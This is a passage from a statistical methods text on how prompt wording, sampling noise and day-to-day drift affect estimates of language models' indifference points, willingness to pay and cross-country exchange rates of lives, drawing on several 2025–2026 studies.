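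The same changes affected other models very differently. GPT-4o's prices varied by about 42%, and Mixtral's ran from €0.55 to €31.98. Llama's stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in English, but rose to €6.14 in French and above €1,000 in Chinese. Testing only the English versions would have suggested that Llama's price hardly depends on the prompt.

Some of the variation has causes other than wording. A user might reasonably pay more to see a lawyer on time than a hairdresser, and asking for reasoning changes how the model reaches its answer. But Claude's prices still vary by about 20% without the three named appointments. The largest gap among the remaining five versions is between the original and the first-person version, which describe the same offer.

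Cedro and colleagues also found a case in which changing a single white space made Gemini 2.0 Flash reject an offer it had accepted, even at temperature 0. We can infer little from this about the size of the effect, because at that temperature a tiny shift in the probabilities is enough to flip an answer close to the indifference point.

### The variance of an average over wordings

Suppose the researcher uses *k* wordings, collects *m* answers to each, and averages the logs of the *k* indifference points. If the wordings behave like random draws from all the acceptable ones, the variance of her average is

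Var = ω²/k + s²/(km)

Here ω² is the wording variance, and s² is the sampling variance per answer, so the estimate from one wording has sampling variance s²/m.

For Claude, the observed variance between versions is 0.235², or 0.0552. Sampling error accounts for about 0.06², or 0.0036, of this, which leaves 0.0516 for ω² and makes ω about 0.227. Since each price came from 500 answers, s² is 500 × 0.0036, or 1.8. These values give the following errors:

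| Design | Total answers | Standard error (natural log) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 500 answers | 500 | 0.235 | within a factor of 1.58 |
| 1 wording, 5,000 answers | 5,000 | 0.228 | within a factor of 1.56 |
| 10 wordings, 50 answers each | 500 | 0.094 | within a factor of 1.20 |
| 10 wordings, 500 answers each | 5,000 | 0.074 | within a factor of 1.16 |
| 50 wordings, 10 answers each | 500 | 0.068 | within a factor of 1.14 |

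Collecting ten times as many answers to one wording barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 500 answers over ten wordings cuts it by more than half. Fifty wordings with 10 answers each give a smaller error than ten wordings with 500 each, even though they use a tenth as many answers in total.

The usual interval for a single wording also becomes less reliable as the number of answers grows. With 500 answers, Claude's nominal 95% interval would contain the average over all wordings only about 38% of the time. With 5,000 answers this falls to 13%, because the interval shrinks around the indifference point for that one wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern when language models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable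 coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

Prompt wording and sampling noise contribute equally to the error when each wording has s²/ω² answers, which is about 35 for Claude. If new wordings take no extra work, adding wordings always reduces the error more than collecting proportionally more answers per wording. If writing and checking one wording takes as much work as collecting *c* answers, the best number of answers per wording is √(c·s²/ω²), or about 59 for Claude when *c* is 100.

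In the promise example, sampling noise is a bigger problem because the curve is gentle and there are only 100 answers. The researcher doesn't know her wording variance, but she can borrow values from Claude and GPT-4o to see how much it might matter:

| Answers to the one wording | Sampling error only | With Claude's wording variance | With GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $44–$226 | $40–$253 | $32–$315 |
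| 1,000 | $77–$129 | $60–$167 | $43–$234 |

With 1,000 answers and a wording variance like GPT-4o's, an interval that accounts for both wording and sampling noise is about as wide as the one she first computed from 100 answers.

### Estimating the two parts

The subtraction used for Claude works whenever each wording has enough answers to fit its own curve. The researcher computes the variance of the log indifference points across wordings and subtracts the average of their squared standard errors. If the result is negative, she sets the wording variance to zero.

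A result of zero doesn't show that wording has no effect. If she used five wordings with 100 answers each, and the slope were that of the promise example and the wording variance were Claude's, the subtraction would give zero or less about 46% of the time, because the sampling error of each estimate is nearly twice the true spread between wordings.

Even without sampling error, a few wordings determine their spread poorly. If the log indifference points are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is:

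| Number of wordings | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × the estimate | 6.3 × the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.9 × |
| 8 | 0.66 × | 2.0 × |
| 20 | 0.76 × | 1.5 × |
| 50 | 0.84 × | 1.2 × |

For Claude's eight versions, the observed 0.235 is therefore compatible with anything from 0.16 to 0.48.

The observed spread already includes both wording effects and sampling noise, so an interval for the average doesn't require separating them. The average of Claude's log prices corresponds to €8.89, and the standard error is 0.235/√8, or 0.083. With only eight wordings, the multiplier should come from the t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which gives 2.36 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from about €7.30 to €10.80, which excludes the original prompt's price of €11.09.

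That interval is for the average over wordings. The price from one further English version could vary much more, with a 95% range of about €4.90 to €16. A reader who plans to use a new prompt needs the wider range.

### Mixed-effects logistic models

When each wording has only a few answers, separate curves are unstable and many have no finite slope. A mixed-effects model fits all the wordings together:

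log-odds = (a + uⱼ) + (b + vⱼ)x

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are the amounts by which wording *j* shifts the intercept and the slope. Both are assumed to be normally distributed with mean zero, and the software estimates their variances along with *a* and *b*. If the slope is the same for every wording, the indifference point for wording *j* is −(a + uⱼ)/b. The standard deviation of the indifference points across wordings is then the standard deviation of uⱼ divided by *b*.

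Because the shift in log-odds is divided by the slope, a change in wording can have a large effect on choice frequencies but a small effect on the indifference point. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on a stock-trading scenario in which an agent could break a rule. The study varied names, formatting, tool labels and phrasing without changing the decision, and collected 300 answers to each version. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of violations varied by about 71 percentage points between versions. A change that large is a shift of at least 3.5 in log-odds, which would move the indifference point by a factor of at least 160 if the choice curve had a slope of 1.59, and at least about 4 if the slope were 6.

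Fitting one ordinary curve to the pooled answers hides this variation and flattens the slope. Suppose a model has a slope of 6 for every wording, but its indifference points vary between wordings as much as Mixtral's did. The pooled curve would have a slope of about 3, so the model would appear to switch gradually even though it switches fairly sharply at a different amount for each wording.

Lin provides a template in the statistics language R for such models, which can include separate effects for conversations and prompts. He warns that standard errors that ignore this grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more. For Claude, the factor would be nearly four (0.06 when ignoring the grouping, 0.235 when accounting for it).

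Mixed-effects models have the same weakness as the subtraction method when there are few wordings. The software often estimates the wording variance as exactly zero, so the reported interval is the same-prompt interval.

### Resampling wordings first

The bootstrap described earlier, which draws whole wordings, also gives an interval for the average if the researcher computes the mean log indifference point of each resample. Some analysts also resample the answers within each drawn wording. This counts sampling noise twice, because the observed differences between wordings already include it. With eight wordings, the extra step would make the standard error about 37% too large if wording had no effect. It makes little difference when wording variance is much larger than sampling variance, as with Claude.

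Resampling only within each prompt is a more serious mistake if the claim is about prompts in general. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) did this with ten prompts in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They report that prompts explain 36.4% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, with a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1%. That interval applies to repeating the study with the same ten prompts. A rough calculation that treats the ten as a sample of similar prompts, and holds the other parts of the variance fixed, gives 21% to 66%.

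### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have used generalizability theory since the 1970s to solve a broader version of this problem. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for tests scored by people. It divides the variance of a score among all the conditions that could have been different, such as the rater, the task and the day. A G-study estimates the parts from a pilot in which every condition occurs with every other. A D-study then divides each part by the number of conditions that a planned study would average over. The formula with ω²/k and s²/(km) is a D-study with wording as the only condition besides repetition.

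*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Reliability across repeated runs is 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 once prompts and models also count as sources of error. Five runs of the same prompt and model raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

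In Kishore's example, four prompts gave a very imprecise estimate of the variance between prompts: 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore chose the variances for the example, so it isn't evidence of their size in real models. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases.

The theory also distinguishes absolute from relative error. A wording that raises every model's price by 20% affects the claim that a model values an hour at €11, but not the ranking of the models. If every model gets the same wordings, only wordings that affect some models more than others can change the ranking.

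A researcher estimating an indifference point should use every prompt wording at every stakes level. Otherwise, the effect of a wording that encourages promise-breaking could look like an effect of the stakes. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in different languages, instead drew ten prompts at random from 125 for each combination of language and topic. The particular prompt explained up to 45% of the variance within a combination, but the design could not separate the effect of one wording from the effects of the features used to build it.

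### How large wording variance is

Decompositions published in 2026 disagree widely about how much wording matters:

| Study and outcome | Share due to prompts | Share due to repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Haase: originality of ideas | 36% | 11% |
| Haase: number of ideas | 4% | 34% |
| Romanou: correct answers, open-weight models | about half | included in the prompt share |
| Romanou: correct answers, commercial models | over 25% | included in the prompt share |
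| Messing: safety ratings | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Messing: multiple-choice accuracy | 2.7% | under 1% |

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers to each prompt. For single answers, sampling affected the number of ideas much more than prompts did. But about 11% of the variance came from prompts that affected some models more than others, and for a claim about one model this should be added to the 4% from wording. The total of 15% is larger than the sampling variance of an average over three answers. Their figure for originality overstates the effect of wording alone, because several prompts were strategies meant to improve the ideas, such as asking the model to take on a creative persona.

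Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report the highest shares in *Brittlebench*, where they altered standard test questions with typos, extra punctuation and paraphrases. They ran each version once, so they could not separate sampling noise from prompt effects, and they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. Plain paraphrases were among the mildest changes for most models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points in the worst paraphrase condition and 6.5 points in the worst condition with typos and similar changes.

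Messing's low figures are instead shares of the variance of a benchmark average, after each component has been divided by the number of questions, prompts or runs in the study. In the safety ratings, the wording had almost no effect of its own, but 12% of the variance came from wordings that affected some judges more than others.

Value questions may be more sensitive to wording than factual ones. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, in 30 versions that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. They added the standard deviation between versions to the standard deviation between ten random seeds, and compared the sum with the differences between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from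 its reference answer in 25 of the 29 other versions.

Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise. Their ratio also applies only to giving the survey once, and averaging over 30 versions would reduce the noise considerably. Their data are therefore a better argument for using many wordings than for giving up on the survey.

None of these studies measured indifference points, so a researcher can't take ω from them. She needs to estimate it in a pilot with her own dilemma and models.

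### The trolley replication

An earlier study had reported that a reasoning model from OpenAI was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. It used a single prompt for each of two dilemmas, one about diverting a runaway trolley and one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. The original asked "Should I pull the lever?" and referred to the dilemma only by name. These are some of the percentages of utilitarian answers, with 100 answers per cell:

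| Model and dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Dilemma described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

Sampling error is at most 5 percentage points in any cell, so it explains almost none of the larger differences. On the trolley dilemma, all four models were nearly unanimous once the prompt described the scene or asked about permissibility. GPT-4o's figure on the original prompt was low mostly because 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear choice.

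An average across the four versions would be a poor summary here, because GPT-4o's 57% on the trolley dilemma doesn't describe its answers to any of them. The researcher would learn more by investigating why two prompts trigger refusals. The variance formula is useful for the differences that remain after she has dealt with refusals and similar causes.

Himmelreich also found that a model's answers can change between days, a source of error separate from wording and sampling noise. GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 answers on 5 March, but in only 14% of 100 answers on 14 March. The model version and settings were the same, and the difference is more than four standard errors. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. If the indifference point drifts between days with variance δ², the formula needs an additional term δ²/d, where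 *d* is the number of days on which data are collected. Collecting more answers or testing more wordings on the same day does not reduce this term.

### Random draws or fixed conditions

Treating wordings as random draws goes back to a dispute in psycholinguistics. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized experimenters for drawing conclusions about a whole language from a few words. Their statistics accounted for variation between participants but not between words, an error he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's criticism to tests of language models and recommends mixed-effects models.

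The error is just as large for Claude's prices. If two wordings of a question differ as much as the English versions do, and each has 500 answers, about 62% of such pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. This also affects comparisons within *Cash or Comfort?*. Claude's price was nearly twice as high for the lawyer as for the hairdresser, but each appointment had only one prompt, and the lawyer version, as printed, also drops the word "that". Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that with only one example per condition, the example rather than the condition may have caused the effect.

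The opposing view is that prompts are rarely random samples. Researchers write them on purpose, and differences between them can have identifiable causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) therefore varies the order, labels and framing of answers as controlled conditions instead of averaging over them. Himmelreich likewise chose each version to test a particular explanation. A related argument appears in an old reply to Clark, which holds that careful matching or counterbalancing of the items removes much of the bias, so the ordinary analysis is then sufficient (summarized in Schuurman, 2011).

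If Claude's eight English versions are the only ones of interest, their average has an error of 0.06/√8, or 0.021, and the interval is about €8.50 to €9.30. If they represent other possible versions as well, the interval widens to €7.30 to €10.80.

*Linear mixed-effects models for within-participant psychology experiments* classifies a factor as fixed if the study includes every level of interest, and as random if it includes only a sample of them. The order of two options is a fixed factor because only two orders exist. If the researcher uses each order equally often, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did, order adds no uncertainty to the average. Free phrasing is closer to a random factor, since nobody can list every acceptable way to describe the promise.

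Researchers could more easily treat phrasing as fixed if they knew which of its features matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 prompts for judging text by features such as role descriptions, sentence structure and presentation of the criteria. None of these three reliably predicted how well different models agreed. This supports treating phrasing as random, but only weakly, because the study measured agreement between models rather than the level of their scores.

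### What counts as a paraphrase

The wording variance depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. This mattered in his multiple-choice data, where a fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter and many responses were cut off. Scoring those as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring that rejects correct answers worded in unexpected ways.

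Kishore's rules are similar, but he counts the output format as an irrelevant feature that researchers should vary. Messing's stricter rule is safer for dilemmas, because a format that changes how often a model refuses can also change the indifference point. Under Messing's rule, the first-person version of the waiting prompt in *Cash or Comfort?* counts as a rewording, but the reasoning version and the three named appointments are different measurements.

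Romanou and colleagues accept a change to a prompt if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. A dilemma has no correct answer, so people have to judge whether two versions are the same question. Kishore suggests that two experts confirm that they are before data collection. The experts might well reject one of Himmelreich's versions, since an action can be permissible without being what someone should do.

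Paraphrases can also be too similar. If a language model writes all of them in its default style, they will cover few of the ways people would ask the question, and the estimated wording variance will be too low.

There is a case for not paraphrasing an established questionnaire at all, though it doesn't extend to invented dilemmas, which have no official wording to preserve. Nguyen and Ahmad had reworded a question about the importance of God because one model refused the original. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, and restoring the survey's wording lowered its median noise ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. The rewording had also hidden a refusal that they needed to report.

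In the promise example, the researcher could reorder the sentences, change the names, or write "lose $100" instead of "suffer a loss of $100". Making the promise to a colleague instead of a friend changes the dilemma, because breaking it might be worse. If she wants a price for promises in general, she should also vary who receives the promise, but as a separate factor with several wordings for each kind of promise.

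## What the uncertainty means for reported exchange rates

Researchers often go one step further and divide one indifference point by another. Suppose the researcher in the promise example writes a second dilemma, in which the model can spare the stranger the loss by telling a lie. If the indifference point is $200 for the lie and $100 for the promise, she might report an exchange rate of 2:1, meaning that one lie counts as much as two broken promises. (Strictly, this also assumes that a $200 loss matters twice as much to the model as a $100 loss.)

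### Dividing one indifference point by another

On the log scale, the exchange rate is the difference between two indifference points, and the variances of independent estimates add. If both dilemmas get 100 answers and have a slope of 1.59, each indifference point has a standard error of 0.18 log10 units. The standard error of the difference is √(0.18² + 0.18²), or 0.255, and 1.96 times that is 0.50. The exchange rate is uncertain by a factor of 10^0.50, or 3.2, in either direction. A reported rate of 2:1 has a 95% interval from 0.63:1 to 6.3:1, so the model may weigh the two acts equally or give more weight to the broken promise.

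Dividing the ends of the two separate intervals would give a factor of 5.1, which is too wide because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. For the same reason, two goods can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Here the intervals overlap until one estimate is 5.1 times the other, but a ratio of 3.2 is already significant at the 5% level.

When the intervals are lopsided, the lower limit of the ratio combines the lower half of the first interval with the upper half of the second, and the upper limit does the reverse. For example, one model has an indifference point of $975 (profile interval $440 to $2,400) and another has one of $100 ($43 to $230). Their ratio is 9.8:1, with an interval from about 3.1:1 to 33:1. If either curve is so flat that its interval is unbounded, the interval for the ratio is unbounded too.

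### Telling two goods apart

A study has 80% power if it would find a significant difference 80% of the time. This requires the log of the true ratio *R* to be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). In the running example, the sampling variance per answer is 3.26, so the number of answers per good is

N = 2 × 3.26 × (2.80 / log₁₀R)²

| True exchange rate | Answers per good |
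|---|---|
| 1.25:1 | 5,440 |
| 1.5:1 | 1,650 |
| 2:1 | 560 |
| 3:1 | 225 |
| 5:1 | 105 |

With 100 answers per good, a study has about a 22% chance of distinguishing a true exchange rate of 2:1 from 1:1. An estimate has to reach 3.2:1 to be significant, so the studies that do detect a difference overstate it.

She could avoid collecting most of these answers by trading the goods against each other directly, for example by asking whether the model would tell one lie to avoid breaking one, three or ten promises. She would then need to fit only one curve instead of two. If its slope were also 1.59, she could detect a 2:1 exchange rate with about 280 answers in total, compared with about 1,130 for two curves.

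These numbers all apply to a single wording. If wording shifted each dilemma's indifference point independently, and by as much as it shifted Claude's price for an hour's wait, 560 answers per good would give the exchange rate to within a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.6. A shift that affects both goods equally cancels out, which is a good reason to use matching wordings for the two dilemmas.

### Exchange rates between lives

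The most widely discussed exchange rates for language models come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan.

They first described two states of the world, such as different numbers of people saved from terminal illness in two countries, and asked the model which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and they asked about each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

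P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Finally, they fitted a curve to the mean utilities for each country, with *N* as the number of lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same height. If the slope *a* is the same for both, one life in Japan equals exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a) lives in the United States. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are at stake, which a single number doesn't show.

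The formula, like the one for the indifference point, divides by a slope, so a flat curve magnifies any error. Mazeika and colleagues dropped a good when the mean squared error of its curve exceeded 0.05, but the rates that pass this cutoff can differ greatly in precision. At the limit, a typical point is about 0.22 utility units from the curve. That distance corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in lives if utility rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in lives, and to a factor of 5.6 if it rises by only 0.3.

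The exchange-rate section and its figure captions give single numbers without intervals. The paper's robustness checks report correlations between the utilities obtained with different languages, phrasings and option labels. These correlations were high, but that is only weak evidence that the exchange rates are stable. Suppose a study measures utilities for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in two countries. With one wording, the utilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first country and 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the second, giving an exchange rate of 10:1. With another wording, they are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both, giving a rate of 1:1. The correlation between the two sets of eight utilities is 0.91.

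A confidence interval for an exchange rate would require resampling the answers to each pair, refitting both the Thurstonian model and the curves, and recording the exchange rate each time. That interval would still cover only the sampling variance for one wording of the questions.

### The dispute over framing

One critic reran the experiments with the released code and then changed the question. The original prompt asks which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, without mentioning what happens to the other group. The critic's version spells out the cost, so that one option saves 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die, and the other does the opposite. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1:1:

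| Exchange rate | Paper | Critic's rerun, original prompt | Critic's rerun, cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lives per life in Japan | about 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | about 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that his team's results were reproducible, with "nearly identical exchange rates across multiple runs". This doesn't contradict the critic, because repeated runs show only sampling variance, while the new prompt changed the rate for American lives by a factor of 3.7.

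The two framings are also too few to give a useful interval for framings in general. Their average exchange rate is 3.2:1, with a standard error of 0.29 in base-10 logs. With only two values, the t-distribution multiplies this error by 12.7, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of more than 4,000 in each direction. The researchers would need more framings, ideally written by people who don't know which results to expect.

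The two sides also disagreed about whether the prompts are equivalent. The critic thought they were, if one reads the original question as the paper does. Mazeika agreed the team should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome rules out the other, but he said stating this implies different states of the world, so he wouldn't expect the same utilities. If he is right, the critic measured a different exchange rate and the original rate is still valid, but only for preferences between pieces of news. The claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten American lives for a Japanese one sounds like a prediction about decisions, and the reframed prompt is closer to a decision.

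Mazeika wrote that letting the model reason before it answered also brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He compared the rates without and with reasoning to quick and deliberate thinking in people, and argued that the models still have meaningful utilities, which depend on how much computation goes into the answer. A paper should therefore treat reasoning as a fixed condition and report the rates with and without it separately.

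### Offering a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the country differences depended on forcing a choice in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, with three trials of each. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. On a four-point scale without that option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

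Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not compute exchange rates, so their result can't show whether GPT-4o would still be neutral between one life and ten. The preferences in the forced choices disappeared when the model had another way to answer. They may have been weak, or training may have taught the model to answer "No preference" about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

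Mazeika argued that forced choices can represent indifference well enough. For example, an indifferent model might always pick whichever option is labelled A, and averaging over both orders then gives 50%. This works for a single pair, but if the model does this over a whole range of stakes, the averaged choice curve is flat at 50% and every amount in that range is an indifference point. A logistic fit would still return one number near the middle of the range. Researchers should therefore also plot the two orders separately, and report a range if they find such a plateau.

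### Willingness to pay

Economists often estimate many exchange rates at once. They offer a choice between two products that differ in price and several other features, then fit a logistic model to the differences. For hotel rooms, the log-odds of choosing room A might be

β_price × (difference in price) + β_view × (difference in view) + …

The willingness to pay for a better view is −β_view/β_price, the extra price that brings these log-odds back to zero when nothing else differs. It is an indifference point measured in money. Because it is a ratio of two estimates, it has the problems that Fieller's method addresses.

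In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 pairs of rooms in Hong Kong at temperature 0, so the standard errors describe how much the estimates would vary with new pairs of rooms. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for a harbour view was HK$116, compared with HK$771 in an earlier study of human guests. When the researchers swapped the order of the rooms, GPT-4o's figure rose to HK$365.

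The tables list willingness to pay as single values, but GPT-4o's HK$116 for the view is uncertain. The view's coefficient was not significant even at the 10% level, so a 95% interval for the willingness to pay would include zero and extend to at least about HK$250. Reusens and colleagues do plot the spread across paraphrases and across repeated runs at temperature 0.7. The spread was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and largest for Llama 3.3 70B.

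Their estimates also broke down in two ways. When they described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the answers were separated and the statistical model had no finite estimates. When they described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel club was HK$92,562. The prices of any two rooms differed by at most HK$1,600, so this estimate is an extrapolation to 58 times the largest difference tested. The answers support little beyond a statement such as "more than HK$1,600".

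In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) handled the uncertainty more thoroughly. He gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels in New York and estimated how much each model would pay for one more point in a hotel's review score, at a nightly rate of $250. Five models nearly always picked the first hotel listed, and three others had a price or review coefficient too weak to use. For the remaining 20, he resampled whole pairs of hotels 500 times. The estimates were $107 for GPT-5.4 (95% interval $94 to $121) and $68 for Gemma 2 9B ($59 to $78).

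These narrow intervals apply to one prompt format. In a retest on a subset of the tasks, Gemma 2 9B's value fell from $70 to $43 when the hotel descriptions were in a structured data format, and rose to $98 when the price came first in an otherwise similar description. Each of these changes in presentation moved the estimate well outside the interval. Asking the model to book for a value-conscious client raised the value to $215, although that arguably changes the question.

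Kireyev also left one ratio blank, the one for Phi-4 Mini in the structured format. The model's price coefficient was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.14, so the data could not show whether price affected its choices at all. The coefficient's *g*, which is used to detect weak slopes, is above 80, so any finite dollar value would have been meaningless.

### A reliability score is not an interval

*EconEvals* (2025) pairs each preference estimate with a measure of consistency. In one test, where choices depend on an interest rate, the preference score is the annual rate that best matches the model's choices, and the reliability score is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the remaining distance between the choices and that rate.

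A low reliability score exposes a model that chooses erratically, which the best-fitting rate alone would not reveal. But reliability measures fit, and a good fit can leave the rate itself uncertain, so a paper needs to report both the reliability score and a confidence interval for the rate. Suppose a model accepts every delay that pays 10% a year and rejects every delay that pays 5%, and the test includes no rates in between. Any rate between 5% and 10% matches the choices perfectly, so reliability is 1, but the rate is known only to within a factor of two. Conversely, a model that switches gradually may have low reliability, but thousands of answers could still precisely locate the rate at which it accepts half the time.

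*EconEvals* also includes competency tests, which help separate preferences from mistakes. In one of its tradeoff tests, the model assigns workers to tasks and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. The competency tests measure how well it can maximize each goal on its own. A model that can't do either reliably may choose assignments that fall between the two goals only because it made mistakes.

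### Averages that include limits

*Cash or Comfort?* reported Mixtral's average price as €252.72, which is misleading because limits were averaged as if they were measurements. The entry for "over €1,000" alone accounts for 99% of the average.

Exchange rates can fall much further outside the plotted range. In *Utility Engineering*, a chart comparing the wellbeing of individuals labels one rate as 6.4 × 10²¹. The accompanying plot of utilities covers only 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, so this rate comes from extending the fitted curves by many powers of ten. The paper sometimes combines rates by taking a geometric mean, the usual choice for ratios, but a value this large still distorts the result. If nine rates were 1:1 and the tenth were 6.4 × 10²¹, their geometric mean would be about 150:1.

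When an indifference point is known only as a limit, it can still be used to calculate a limit on the exchange rate. If one good's indifference point is above $10,000 and another's is $100, the exchange rate is above 100:1, or above about 44:1 after allowing for the second good's upper limit of $226. If both indifference points are above $10,000, the ratio could be anything. For a summary over many scenarios, the median works as long as fewer than half of the values lie beyond the same end of the range. Statistical models for censored data, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study, can also use a value recorded as "over €1,000" without converting it to an exact number.

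### Rankings of many goods

Ranking goods by their estimated values can make noise look like real differences. Suppose a model values 11 goods exactly equally, and a researcher measures each as in the running example. The highest and lowest estimates would typically differ by a factor of about 3.7, and the chart would show a smooth hierarchy between them. Testing all 55 pairs of goods at the 5% level would produce two or three false differences on average, and at least one in roughly two-thirds of such studies.

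The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 55 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0009. Detecting a 2:1 exchange rate with 80% power would then take about 1,240 answers per good instead of 560. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones, which suits a researcher who is exploring many goods and can accept a few mistakes. In Kireyev's study, 155 of 184 coefficients were significant at the 5% level before correction. All 155 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and 138 did under Bonferroni.

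He also computed an interval for each model's rank. He used the same resampled hotel pairs for every model, so he could rank all 20 models in each resample and see how much each one's rank varied. GPT-5.4 ranked 19th for willingness to pay, with an interval from 18th to 19th, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini ranked 12th, with an interval from 11th to 14th. The intervals did not overlap for 148 of the 190 pairs of models. Requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than testing the ratio, so the data can probably distinguish more than 148 pairs.

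A reported ranking may be reliable even when the reported amounts are not, because rankings often change less when the prompt changes. In Kireyev's retest, the order of the models correlated with the original order at 0.89 or higher under the three formats that asked for a single letter, and at 0.70 when the models reasoned first, although these figures cover only five or six models. In the dispute over lives, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria above those in Japan, and lives in Japan above those in the United States, with both prompts, but the ratio between Nigeria and the United States fell from about 12:1 to 2:1.

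The largest exchange rate in a study needs the most caution, because when a pair ranks first out of 55, part of its lead is probably due to chance. Before publishing it as a headline result, the researcher should measure that pair again with new answers and new wordings, and report the second estimate.
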